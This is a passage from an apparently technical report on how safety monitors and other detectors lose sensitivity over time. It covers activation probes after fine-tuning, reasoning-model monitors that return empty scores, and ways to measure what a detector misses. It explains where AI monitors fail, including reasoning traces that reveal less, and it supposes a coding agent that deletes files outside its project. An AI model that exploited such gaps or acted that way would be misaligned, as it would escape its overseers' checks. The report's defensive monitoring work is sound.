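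Tsatsos measured how far real training moves a model's activations. Four models in the study were distilled, meaning that developers had fine-tuned a base model on reasoning text written by a stronger model. For the same prompts, the cosine between the distilled and base activations was 0.79 to 0.96, or angles of about 16° to 38°. In a preliminary run, models trained only by reinforcement learning had a cosine of at least 0.9998, an angle of about 1° or less, so Tsatsos left them out of the main experiment.

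| Change to the activations | Turn of individual vectors | AUC of the unchanged probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.02 (Sahoo and colleagues) | About 31° | Fell from 0.85 to 0.50 |
| Distillation (Tsatsos) | About 16° to 38° | Changed by −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Reinforcement learning only (Tsatsos) | About 1° or less | Not measured |

Real training rotated the vectors about as far as the noise did, but the probes still worked. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and a few very large coordinates can dominate the angle between two vectors.

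Random noise probably mixes up toxic and harmless comments because it moves each vector in its own direction. Training tends to move similar prompts in similar ways, so the two groups can stay apart even when both have moved a long way.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested drift that adds the same fixed vector to every comment. According to their equations, this changes every score by nearly the same amount, so the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, should hardly change. Yet they report that the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest size for every type of drift, including this one. Their equations don't explain that result, so someone should replicate it before anyone treats 0.02 as a danger level.

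In an appendix, Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the drift they added may not resemble real updates. They also list the size of drift in production as an unknown.

Their claim that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) makes toxic content harder to separate is weak for another reason. The instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so size could account for the difference. Tsatsos compared base and instruction-tuned models of the same size in four families, and in all four, a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model had a higher AUC than one trained on the base model.

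### Probes on models that developers really updated

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran the most extensive test with real updates. Duan trained probes at six depths in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and applied the unchanged probes to the updated models. The test covered 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, depth and probe.

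Some of the updates quantized the model, and others used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Developers can keep these weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies the same method to a quantized model.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
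| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Nearly half the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC after fine-tuning. Merging made no difference, so the new weights caused the loss rather than the way developers served them. Quantization did little harm, presumably because, unlike fine-tuning, it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour.

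The loss of sensitivity was often larger than the change in AUC suggests:

| What the probe detects | AUC before the update | Median change in AUC | Median change in sensitivity at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
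| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

These medians cover all the updates. A third of the combinations involved quantization, which did almost no harm, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger. The high-stakes examples came from templates, which makes that row less realistic than the others.

The probes for personal information degraded most. Duan suggests that they depend on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning alters more easily than a broad distinction such as harmfulness. Some of the updates also trained the models to remove personal information, which may have directly changed what these probes measure. But the XSTest probes stayed comparatively stable after training on safety and refusals, so retraining a behaviour does not always break the probe that monitors it.

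In most cases, the information was still in the activations. Duan trained new probes on the updated models for 42 combinations, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes had failed because the direction that separates the two classes had moved.

### Why some probes survive

Unlike Duan, who found many losses, Tsatsos found almost none. The AUC of an unchanged probe shifted by −0.015 to +0.053 across distilled and instruction-tuned models and both prompt sets, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

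A turn of that size costs less than one might expect. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the separating direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. For a turn of 30° the share is 87%, which would take an AUC of 0.92 to about 0.89. On the distilled models, the probes kept even more than this formula predicts, 88% to 98% of the separation. Part of the turn was probably in directions to which the probe's weights are insensitive.

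The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained every probe on XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes were also the most stable of the four kinds, with a median loss of only 0.005. Tsatsos's results therefore confirm that XSTest probes remain stable, but they provide little evidence about whether a probe for personal information would.

Which tokens a probe reads may also matter. Duan's probes use the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes that detect who wrote a text between base models and their post-trained versions (models after the later training that turns them into assistants). The probes lost little sensitivity when they read the tokens of the text itself (at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth). They transferred less well at the final position, where the model forms its answer. Authorship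 isn't a safety property, but a probe that reads only the last token may be more fragile.

Sensitivity can change even when AUC is stable. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The AUC had barely changed, so the scores had probably shifted upwards, which would also have raised sensitivity. On another model, the scores could shift downwards and lower it. Duan's sensitivity figures are for a constant false positive rate, which normally requires a new threshold after the update, so they don't show how sensitivity changes if the operator keeps the old threshold.

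All of these updates started from the model the probe was trained on. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead moved ordinary probes between two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activation vectors have the same length. The probes did no better than chance, because a given coordinate means different things in separately trained models.

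Bakker and Louizos got better results by describing each text by its angles to several hundred reference texts that both models had processed. On one dataset, the AUC for detecting unsafe answers was 0.949 when they used a probe on its original model and 0.864 when they transferred it to another model in the group they had used for development. The AUC was only 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the group, but this estimate is very uncertain because unsafe answers were so rare for that model.

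### A monitor that returns no score

A monitor can stop working even if neither the traffic nor the monitored model has changed. Leong tested this with three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as safety monitors. Each had to rate the risk of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts as a number from 0 to 1.

Operators can cap the number of tokens in a reply to save money, and a model's hidden reasoning counts towards the cap. With a cap of 16 tokens, each of the three models returned 0 valid scores out of 100, because it used all 16 tokens on reasoning and sent back an empty reply. With a cap of 500 tokens, the models returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

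The effect on sensitivity depends on how the surrounding software handles an empty reply. Leong's program recorded it as 1.0, the highest risk, so every harmless prompt looked dangerous, which is an easy mistake to notice. A program that recorded empty replies as safe would let every harmful prompt through. Leong describes this second case as hypothetical and has no data on how many services are set up that way.

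A cap of 16 tokens would fail any test, but a somewhat higher one can be harder to catch. For o3, Leong fitted the share of valid replies at a cap of T tokens with the curve

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀))),

where T₅₀ is the cap at which half the replies are valid and k sets how steeply the share rises. For harmless prompts T₅₀ was 46 tokens, and for harmful ones it was 117. The second figure comes from a corrected version of the paper and replaces an earlier estimate of 154.

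| Cap on tokens | Valid scores, harmless prompts (fitted) | Valid scores, harmful prompts (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Over 99% | 13% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 45% |
| 150 | Over 99% | 85% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 100% |

With a cap of 80 tokens, an engineer testing the monitor on ordinary traffic would get a valid score almost every time. But the monitor would return no score for 87% of harmful prompts, and if the software treated those prompts as safe, sensitivity could not exceed 13%. The harmful prompts were longer and had extra text attached, so these differences, rather than harmfulness, may have made o3 reason for longer. The curves apply only to o3 with Leong's instructions.

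Some models returned no score for harmful prompts even with caps of 200 tokens or more. In a small recheck with ten harmful prompts, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of them, o3-mini gave none for nine, and o4-mini gave none for six. All four rated the harmless prompts correctly when they returned a score.

An operator who lowers the cap has changed the detector, so the resulting loss is not drift as defined earlier. But the cap can become too low without the operator changing it, for example if users start sending more complicated prompts that take longer to reason about. The remedy is to count an empty reply as a failure and report it, whatever its cause.

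### New versions under an old name

Many companies rent their classifier from a provider and reach it through an API, which lets their software send text and get a score back. The provider can replace the model behind the API without changing its name. For example, Google's Jigsaw unit ran the Perspective API, which scored comments for toxicity. Jigsaw retrained its models from time to time, so the same comment could receive a different score a year later.

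A company that keeps the threshold it chose for the old version of a classifier may catch fewer true cases with the new version, even if the new version has a higher AUC, because the new version may give lower scores overall.

The same problem occurs when the classifier is a general language model instructed to rate risk. A provider can change how long the model reasons, how readily it refuses or how it formats a number, and any of these changes can affect the monitor. Leong warns that results from such services may not be reproducible after the provider changes the version.

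In July and August 2026, Leong reran three models from earlier tests with the same scoring instructions, and they returned empty or non-numeric replies. One of them was GPT-5.5, which had previously given a valid score every time. Leong has no record of the token cap used for GPT-5.5 in the rerun, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI had changed the model. An operator who doesn't log the exact model version and settings behind every score would face the same uncertainty.

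### When the written reasoning gives less away

A monitor that checks a model's written reasoning can catch a problem only if the reasoning points to it. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files outside its project. Its reasoning mentions the deletion in 90% of those cases, and the monitor catches 95% of the cases with a mention and none of the others, so the monitor's sensitivity is 85.5%. If the agent's successor mentions the deletion in only 60% of cases, sensitivity falls to 57%, even though the monitor still catches 95% of the cases with a mention. A second monitor that checks the agent's commands would not depend on its written reasoning.

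Newer models could write less for harmless reasons. A more capable model may need fewer steps for the same task, or its developer may train it to be brief because every token costs money. A provider may also hide the reasoning from its customers, as in Leong's tests, so a customer's monitor cannot read it.

Even when a model's reasoning is available, classifiers can have trouble judging it if it differs from their training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in which teams judged the safety of reasoning traces. A fine-tuned multilingual classifier scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data, but 0.448 on the competition's test set.

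The team did better with a method that largely avoided interpreting the traces. It checked whether the user's request was harmful and whether the model had refused, and finished third with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 0.66. This method suits a chatbot that receives a harmful request, but it would not help with the coding agent, whose user asked for something harmless.

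To test whether a new model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour, a company has to run the model on tasks where the company can verify misbehaviour independently, then count how many cases the old monitor catches. Traces saved from the previous model can't be used for this test because the new model didn't write them.

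## How fast has sensitivity fallen where detectors have been followed for years?

Monitors of language models are too new to have been tested over many years, so the long-run evidence comes from other fields, such as Android malware detection. Malware researchers have collections of Android apps, labelled by date, that go back more than ten years. They can train a detector on one year's apps, leave it unchanged and test it on apps from each later year.

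### Why random splits hide the decline

Researchers usually test a classifier on labelled examples they kept out of its training data. If they choose those examples at random, the training and test sets cover the same period, and the test can't show any decline.

A random split also makes malware detectors look better than they are. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts a relative of each test program in the training data. Once deployed, a detector also has to classify programs from families that didn't exist when it was trained.

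In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid analyzes how an app's functions call one another. They kept malware at about 10% of the apps, which they estimated was roughly its real-world share.

| How the data were split | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
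|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The F1 score is 2PS/(P + S), where P is precision and S is sensitivity. Precision depends on how common malware is in the test set, so F1 does too, even though sensitivity doesn't. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

Another flaw in some earlier tests was that their harmless apps and malware came from different years. A detector can then score well by recognizing an app's age, for example from its use of functions that Android added later.

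### Area under time

To compare detectors that decline at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time (AUT). Divide the test period into N equal slots, such as months, and let f(xₖ) be the detector's performance in slot k. Then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2,

with the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1. The measure f can be sensitivity, precision or F1, and a detector that stays perfect has an AUT of 1.

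Over 2015 and 2016, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep learning detector. DREBIN was better than the deep learning detector for the first few months but worse over the full two years. An operator who retrains every quarter might therefore choose a different detector from one who can't retrain.

Since AUT is an average, it doesn't show how sensitivity changed over time. A detector whose sensitivity falls from 95% to 80% to 60% over three slots has an AUT of about 0.79, the same as a detector that stays at 79% throughout. The second detector is probably the safer choice for a fourth slot.

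### Malware detectors from 2013 to 2025

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed frozen detectors for much longer. They collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. An app counted as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for the first test.

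| Detector | Sensitivity, 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 98.3% | 49.5% | 35.9% |
| Neural network | 97.5% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| XGBoost | 97.8% | 46.2% | 31.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 95.2% | 44.4% | 30.1% |

All four detectors lost about half their sensitivity within two to four years. They differed from one another by much less than that, so the choice of algorithm mattered little here.

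The loss of sensitivity did not show in the false positive rate, which for LightGBM fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. An operator who tracked only false flags would have thought the detector was improving. The scores had probably shifted downwards, but a lower threshold would not have restored all the lost sensitivity, because the AUC also fell, from 0.996 to 0.780.

Haque and colleagues repeated the test on an older dataset called API Graph, where the AUC fell much less. LightGBM, trained on apps from 2012, had an AUC of 0.989 on apps from 2013 and 0.957 on apps from 2015 to 2018. Its sensitivity still fell from 78% to 55%, and its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 0.6%.

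The averages for 2018 to 2025 do not show the large differences between years. F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from the same research group, helps explain the first fall and the recovery. It gives yearly counts for the ten most common malware families. Nine of them made up 73% of all malware in 2013, 53% in 2016, 10% in 2017 and 6% in 2018, before rising to 24% in 2019. The tenth, dnotua, grew from two apps in 2013 to 18% of all malware in 2017.

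This looks like a change in the mix of types, in which familiar ones disappeared, an unfamiliar one took over and some of the familiar ones later came back. But F1 didn't exactly track the nine families' share, which was smaller in 2021 (5%) than in 2018 even though F1 was higher. The detectors may also have recognized newer relatives of these families.

The fall in F1 between 2023 and 2024 may have little to do with sensitivity. In Kamol and colleagues' data, malware made up 12% of apps in 2023 but only 1.4% in 2024, and Haque and colleagues also had trouble finding recent malware. If LightGBM's sensitivity and false positive rate had stayed at their averages of 36% and 1.3%, the smaller share of malware alone would have lowered F1 from 0.49 to 0.31.

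Kamol and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 alone and found a similar decline. The F1 of a LightGBM detector that used the same kind of features as DREBIN fell from 0.92 in 2014 to 0.40 in 2016–2017 and 0.36 in 2018–2025. When LightGBM also used information about how an app's functions call one another, its average F1 rose from 0.40 in 2016–2017 to 0.48 in 2018–2025, so age alone doesn't determine how badly a detector performs.

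These results are probably worse than ordinary drift would produce, because malware authors try to evade detectors. The tests can't separate evasion from other changes in the apps. A real operator would also retrain long before 2025, although *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the earlier paper, warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### A medical test that fell slowly, then quickly

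The Swedish chlamydia tests lost sensitivity without anyone trying to evade them. By late 2006, the variant they missed caused up to 64% of cases in some areas, so the tests could catch as few as 36% of cases there.

Nobody measured the variant's share before then, but a simple model of its spread gives an idea of the shape. Suppose it caused 0.1% of cases in 2001 and 64% in 2006, and that the ratio of variant cases to other cases grew by the same factor each year. That factor is about 4.5. If the tests caught 95% of the other cases, their sensitivity would have fallen like this:

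| Year | Variant's share of cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 2002 | 0.4% | 95% |
| 2003 | 2% | 93% |
| 2004 | 8% | 87% |
| 2005 | 28% | 68% |
| 2006 | 64% | 34% |

In this model the tests' sensitivity falls by only eight percentage points in the first three years, then by 53 in the last two. A check in 2003 would have given little reason to worry. The same could happen to any detector if a type it misses keeps growing faster than the types it catches.

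This was a laboratory test. A clinical model that predicts risk or reads scans can also be affected by changes in how doctors order tests and record results, so its sensitivity could decline in a different pattern.

### Four phone networks, week by week

Armstrong (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN*, measured sensitivity at much shorter intervals. The data are hourly readings from four mobile phone networks over five weeks in late 2025. Each reading contains 11 measures, such as traffic volume and the number of active users, for one cell, which is the area that a piece of radio equipment serves.

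The detector sorts cells into 15 groups with similar traffic. It flags a reading that lies too far from the average for the cell's group, with a threshold chosen to flag about 20% of normal readings. Because the networks had no labelled faults, Armstrong created them by replacing some readings with ones from another group.

Armstrong trained the detector on the first week and tested it on the next four without retraining:

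| Network | Sensitivity at the start | After 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (537 cells) | 51% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 48% |
| B (4,987 cells) | 76% | 74% | 73% | 64% | 53% |
| C (12,861 cells) | 83% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| D (6,136 cells) | 63% | 61% | 58% | 58% | 57% |

The starting values come from a single run and the others are averages over ten runs, so small differences from the first column mean little.

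Network A hardly changed, though its detector was weak from the start. Networks C and D each lost about seven percentage points at a fairly steady pace. Network B lost 24 points, most of them in the last two weeks. Extending network B's trend from the first two weeks would have predicted a sensitivity of about 69% after four weeks, but the actual figure was 53%.

Networks whose traffic changed more didn't necessarily lose more sensitivity. Armstrong also measured how far the group averages had moved from their first-week positions. After four weeks they had moved further in network C (7.6 units) than in network B (5.6), yet network C lost far less sensitivity. Traffic can change a lot without bringing faulty readings any closer to normal ones.

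The cause of network B's fall is unknown. Records of when operators had taken cells out of service showed no change at the time. The study's main experiment took its replacement readings from the training period. If the weekly test had used the same readings and a fixed threshold, the detector would have judged much the same true cases every week, and sensitivity should hardly have changed. So either the replacement readings or the threshold changed from week to week, and it is unclear from Armstrong's description of the weekly test which one did. If the threshold changed, the falls are not sensitivity drift in the sense used here.

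### A water treatment plant from 2015 to 2019

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector over a longer period but with far fewer true cases, using data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for security research. The model was trained on a week of normal operation in 2015 to learn how the plant's 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) usually behave together. It gives each ten-second period an error score, which is high when the readings differ from the expected values, and raises a flag when the score jumps by more than a threshold.

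In 2015 the model detected 20 of 41 staged attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, or about one false flag every three hours. On normal data from 2017, the rate rose to around 1%, or three to four false flags an hour. The same few sensors repeatedly caused flags, which suggests their normal readings had changed.

Koistinen and colleagues then recalibrated the 2015 model, using the 2017 data to choose a new threshold. On 2019 data, the false positive rate was back at its intended level, but the model could no longer detect attacks effectively.

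Recalibration can have this result because the threshold depends only on normal data. If the model's errors on normal readings have become larger or more erratic, the threshold has to rise, and an attack then has to cause a bigger jump to be noticed. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that the plant had been reconfigured, which would have made the relationships the model had learned out of date. A new threshold could not correct those relationships.

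The evidence for the loss of sensitivity is weaker than that for the rise in false flags. The 2019 recordings last only four hours each and contain five or six attacks on the physical equipment. A model newly trained on the 2017 data also failed to detect the 2019 attacks effectively, so the older model's age can't be the whole explanation. The 2019 attacks may have been harder to detect, or the plant may have changed again after 2017.

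A version of the detector that used network traffic detected 22 of the 41 attacks in 2015 and, after recalibration or retraining, two of six in 2019. Six attacks are too few to establish that sensitivity fell, because a detector whose true detection rate had stayed at 54% would still catch two or fewer of them about 28% of the time.

### What decides the shape

The shapes in these studies differ mainly because new types of true case replaced old ones at different speeds.

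| Shape | Example | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no decline | Phone network A | Any change in traffic had little effect on detection |
| Gradual decline | Phone networks C and D | Traffic changed a little every week |
| Slow at first, then fast | Chlamydia tests, in the model above | A type the tests missed kept outgrowing the others |
| Sudden step | Malware detectors between 2016 and 2017 | Several familiar families almost disappeared at once |
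| Partial recovery | Malware detectors from 2019 to 2022 | Some familiar families returned |

A detector's overall sensitivity changes gradually if the true cases belong to many small types that appear and disappear at different times, but it can drop suddenly if a few types dominate, as the nine malware families did in 2013.

How often a detector is tested also affects whether its decline looks sudden or gradual. The malware results for 2013 to 2025 are yearly, so the step between 2016 and 2017 could have been a steady fall over several months. On network B, an operator who measured only at the start and after four weeks would have seen a single drop of 24 points.

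Detecting a seasonal swing in sensitivity requires monthly or weekly measurements over at least two years. Among these studies, only Pendlebury and colleagues have such a series, and it includes each month just twice, so it would be hard to tell a seasonal swing from chance or from the general decline. Seasonal changes are plausible wherever behaviour follows the calendar, as phone traffic does around holidays. An operator who tests a detector only once a year, in the same month, would miss a drop that recurs at another time of year.

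### How far this applies to AI safety monitors

Armstrong used the same kind of detector on four phone networks over the same five weeks, and the losses ranged from 2 to 24 points. If results differ that much between phone networks, we can't use a rate of decline measured on Android malware to predict how long a monitor of coding agents will stay effective.

Detectors can lose sensitivity faster than they did in the malware studies, even though malware authors try to evade detection. The malware detectors took two to four years to lose half their sensitivity, whereas a detector of AI text can fail on a new model's output on the day that model is released. The inputs to a safety monitor may change just as suddenly whenever a company updates the monitored model, and more slowly as users take up new tasks.

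The reasons why some declines are sudden and others gradual are more likely to apply. If one customer sends 40% of the traffic that a monitor checks and then switches from a chatbot to a coding agent, the monitor's sensitivity could change within a day. If thousands of small customers make the same switch over a year, the change would be gradual and might not be noticeable for the first few months.

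## How can sensitivity be measured while a detector is in service?

The most direct way to find out what a detector misses is to label a random sample of the items it did not flag. On the messaging service, a weekly sample of 10,000 covers about one unflagged message in 99. Reviewers will find on average 0.5 of the 50 misses at release and 4 of the 401 once the new type has spread. They multiply the number they find by 99 to estimate the total.

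| True sensitivity | Misses found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 (60% of weeks) | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 95% | 1 (31% of weeks) | 91% | 63% to 99.7% |
| 60% | 4 (a typical week) | 60% | 37% to 85% |

The intervals overlap, so one week's audit can leave the operator unsure whether anything has happened, even after a fall of 35 points.

Precision depends on the number of misses found, k, much more than on the number of labels. As long as the sample is a small part of the traffic, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

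S(1 − S)/√k.

If a detector's sensitivity is 60%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points requires finding about 22 misses, which takes about 55,000 labels. Estimating it to within 5 points requires about 89 misses and 220,000 labels, or more than 1,800 hours of reading at 30 seconds a message.

Detecting a large fall in sensitivity takes far fewer labels than measuring its size. In 30,000 labels collected over three weeks, reviewers would find an average of 1.5 misses if sensitivity were 95% and 12 if it were 60%. If the operator raises an alarm at five or more misses, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%, and the chance of overlooking a fall to 60% is below 1%.

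### Labelling where misses are likely

Reviewers find more misses for the same effort if they concentrate on items that are more likely to be misses. The operator can correct for the uneven selection as long as it knows each item's chance of being picked. Let πᵢ be that chance for item i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the item turns out to be a miss and 0 otherwise. The inverse-probability estimate of the total number of misses is

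M̂ = Σ mᵢ/πᵢ,

with the sum running over the labelled items. A miss that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four. Each miss contributes 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ, so on average it counts exactly once, provided that no πᵢ is zero. If reviewers have confirmed C of the flagged items, estimated sensitivity is C/(C + M̂).

In stratified sampling, the operator divides the items into groups and samples each at its own rate. Suppose the 20,000 messages just below the threshold hold 80% of the misses. Reviewers who label 5,000 of them will find about 10 misses at release and about 80 after the fall, so the fall is easy to detect. If they label another 5,000 from the rest of the unflagged messages, the standard error of the 60% estimate drops from about 12 points to 8. Most of the remaining error comes from the other 20% of misses, because reviewers rarely find one and each one they find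 counts as 194 in the estimate.

This works only if misses score close to the threshold. Suppose instead that the missed messages of the new type get very low scores, like those the probe that averaged over all tokens gave to harmful requests buried in long prompts. The zone below the threshold then holds only misses of the known types, about 18 of the 401. Reviewers find about five of them, down from 10 at release, and an operator who labels nothing else will conclude that the detector has improved. Reviewers who also label 5,000 messages from the rest find two misses there on average, but in 14% of weeks they find none, and the estimated sensitivity is then about 97%.

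An operator can also let the chance of selection rise smoothly with a risk score, which is called importance sampling. Pinterest has run such a system daily for more than a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy. That is prevalence, not sensitivity, but the estimator works in the same way. The weight of an item in the daily draw is

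w = C · (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models and γ sets how strongly the draw favours risky items. The small constant ε guarantees every item some chance of selection.

In production, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues also show in a simulation that relying too heavily on the score widens the confidence interval. Moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a violation with a low score then carries a very large weight.

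They also simulated a risk score that gets worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed unbiased, and the interval widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift. But even the severely degraded score still tended to rank violations above other content. A type of violation that the score ranks at the bottom would be a harder test.

Combining groups with risk scores offers some protection against a poor score. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested the combination on six datasets by estimating each classifier's overall error rate. On one set of handwritten digit images, it was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, meaning random sampling would have needed about nine times as many labels. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was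 slightly less efficient than random sampling (0.92 times), while the combination was more efficient (1.65 times). On another set of digits, however, importance sampling alone was more efficient than the combination (3.4 times against 2.2 times). The scores came from the classifiers' own outputs, such as their uncertainty, so large gains depend on errors occurring where the classifier is unsure.

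### Planting known cases

Seeded positives are known true cases that the operator inserts into the live stream to see whether the detector flags them. Nobody has to label them, and the operator can insert as many as they like.

Suppose the messaging service sends 200 seeds a week. At a sensitivity of 95%, the detector misses 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If sensitivity on the seeds falls to 90%, it misses about 20. An operator who raises an alarm whenever the detector misses 18 or more seeds in a week will get a false alarm about once in 83 weeks. After the fall, there is a 72% chance of an alarm in the first week and a 92% chance of one within two weeks.

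Seeds have to take the same route as real messages, or they test only part of the system. A single seed sent through the contractor platforms would probably have shown on the first day that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off there. The service also has to stop its seeds before they reach a real recipient. It has to keep them out of the training data too, because the next version of the detector may otherwise learn to recognize the seeds themselves.

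Airports have the longest experience with this method. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, or shows a complete stored image of a bag with a threat inside. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real and learns afterwards that it was a test. The European Commission regulates this practice in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). In the version in force in January 2020, the machine must not give the screener any hint that a projection is coming, authorities must check that projections are realistic and the image libraries are up to date, and a screener should not see the same complete bag image again within 12 months.

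Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of projected threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). For the study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from that airport. They judged that 34% contained a visible artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed a scenario that made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. Screeners who recognize an odd image may be detecting the projection rather than the threat, in which case the hit rate would overstate how well they find real weapons.

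*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that US airport screeners who fall short of a monthly target for detecting projected images must take remedial training. But some airports did not submit their results to the national database in fiscal years 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The missing results limited what the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could learn from the data.

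The TSA also used covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a working checkpoint. These tests cover the whole process, including the search of a passenger's body, but they are harder to run well. GAO reported that the TSA had concluded the pass rates from one programme using role players were unreliable. In 2015, covert tests by government inspectors led the TSA to retrain its entire screening workforce, even though airports were already using projection.

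A detector can't learn to recognize seeds by their quirks unless its developers train it on them. But it can still do better or worse on seeds for irrelevant reasons, for example if every seed is short and in English.

The main weakness of seeds is that they go out of date, as the original test set does. If none of the 200 seeds are of the new type, the detector on the messaging service will still catch 190 of them. If 108 were of the new type, matching its share of harmful messages, the detector would catch about 120. An operator can use seeds to measure the detector's sensitivity to each type, but needs another method to learn which types exist and how common they are.

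New seeds are easy to make for AI-generated text. An operator can have a new generator write 200 texts on the day it is released, and that many would have been enough to reveal the collapse that Nakajima and Mizuno found at GPT-5. An operator can't do this for a new kind of scam or agent misbehaviour until somebody has noticed it.

### Comparing two channels

If another channel is already finding true cases, they can be used to estimate a detector's sensitivity. Suppose channel B finds 200 harmful messages in a week and, according to the logs, detector A flagged 120 of them. If B finds messages independently of A, those 200 can be treated as a random sample of all harmful messages, and A's sensitivity is about 120/200, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval is 53% to 67%, far narrower than a random audit of 10,000 messages would give.

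Ecologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch and tag some animals, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of the second batch with tags shows what share of the whole population they tagged the first time. The size of the population follows from

N̂ = n_A · n_B / m,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers found by each channel and m is the number found by both. With 599 confirmed flags from A, N̂ is 599 × 200/120, or 998, almost exactly the true 1,000.

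According to *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, unknown sensitivity is one of the main reasons epidemiologists adopted capture-recapture. They compare lists of patients from different sources, such as doctors' reports and hospital records. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* found that routine phone surveillance in the Italian region of Marche had detected only about 14% of the children with sudden limb weakness, which doctors track as a possible sign of polio. The second chlamydia test in Sweden applied the same idea, since it could detect infections that the first test missed.

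Two channels often find the same easy cases. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that A and B find true case i. Among the cases B finds, the expected share that A flagged is approximately

S + Cov(a, b)/b̄,

where b̄ is B's average probability of finding a case. The second term is the bias. It is zero if the cases that are easy for B are no easier for A than the others. Here is its effect on the messaging service when B always finds 200 messages:

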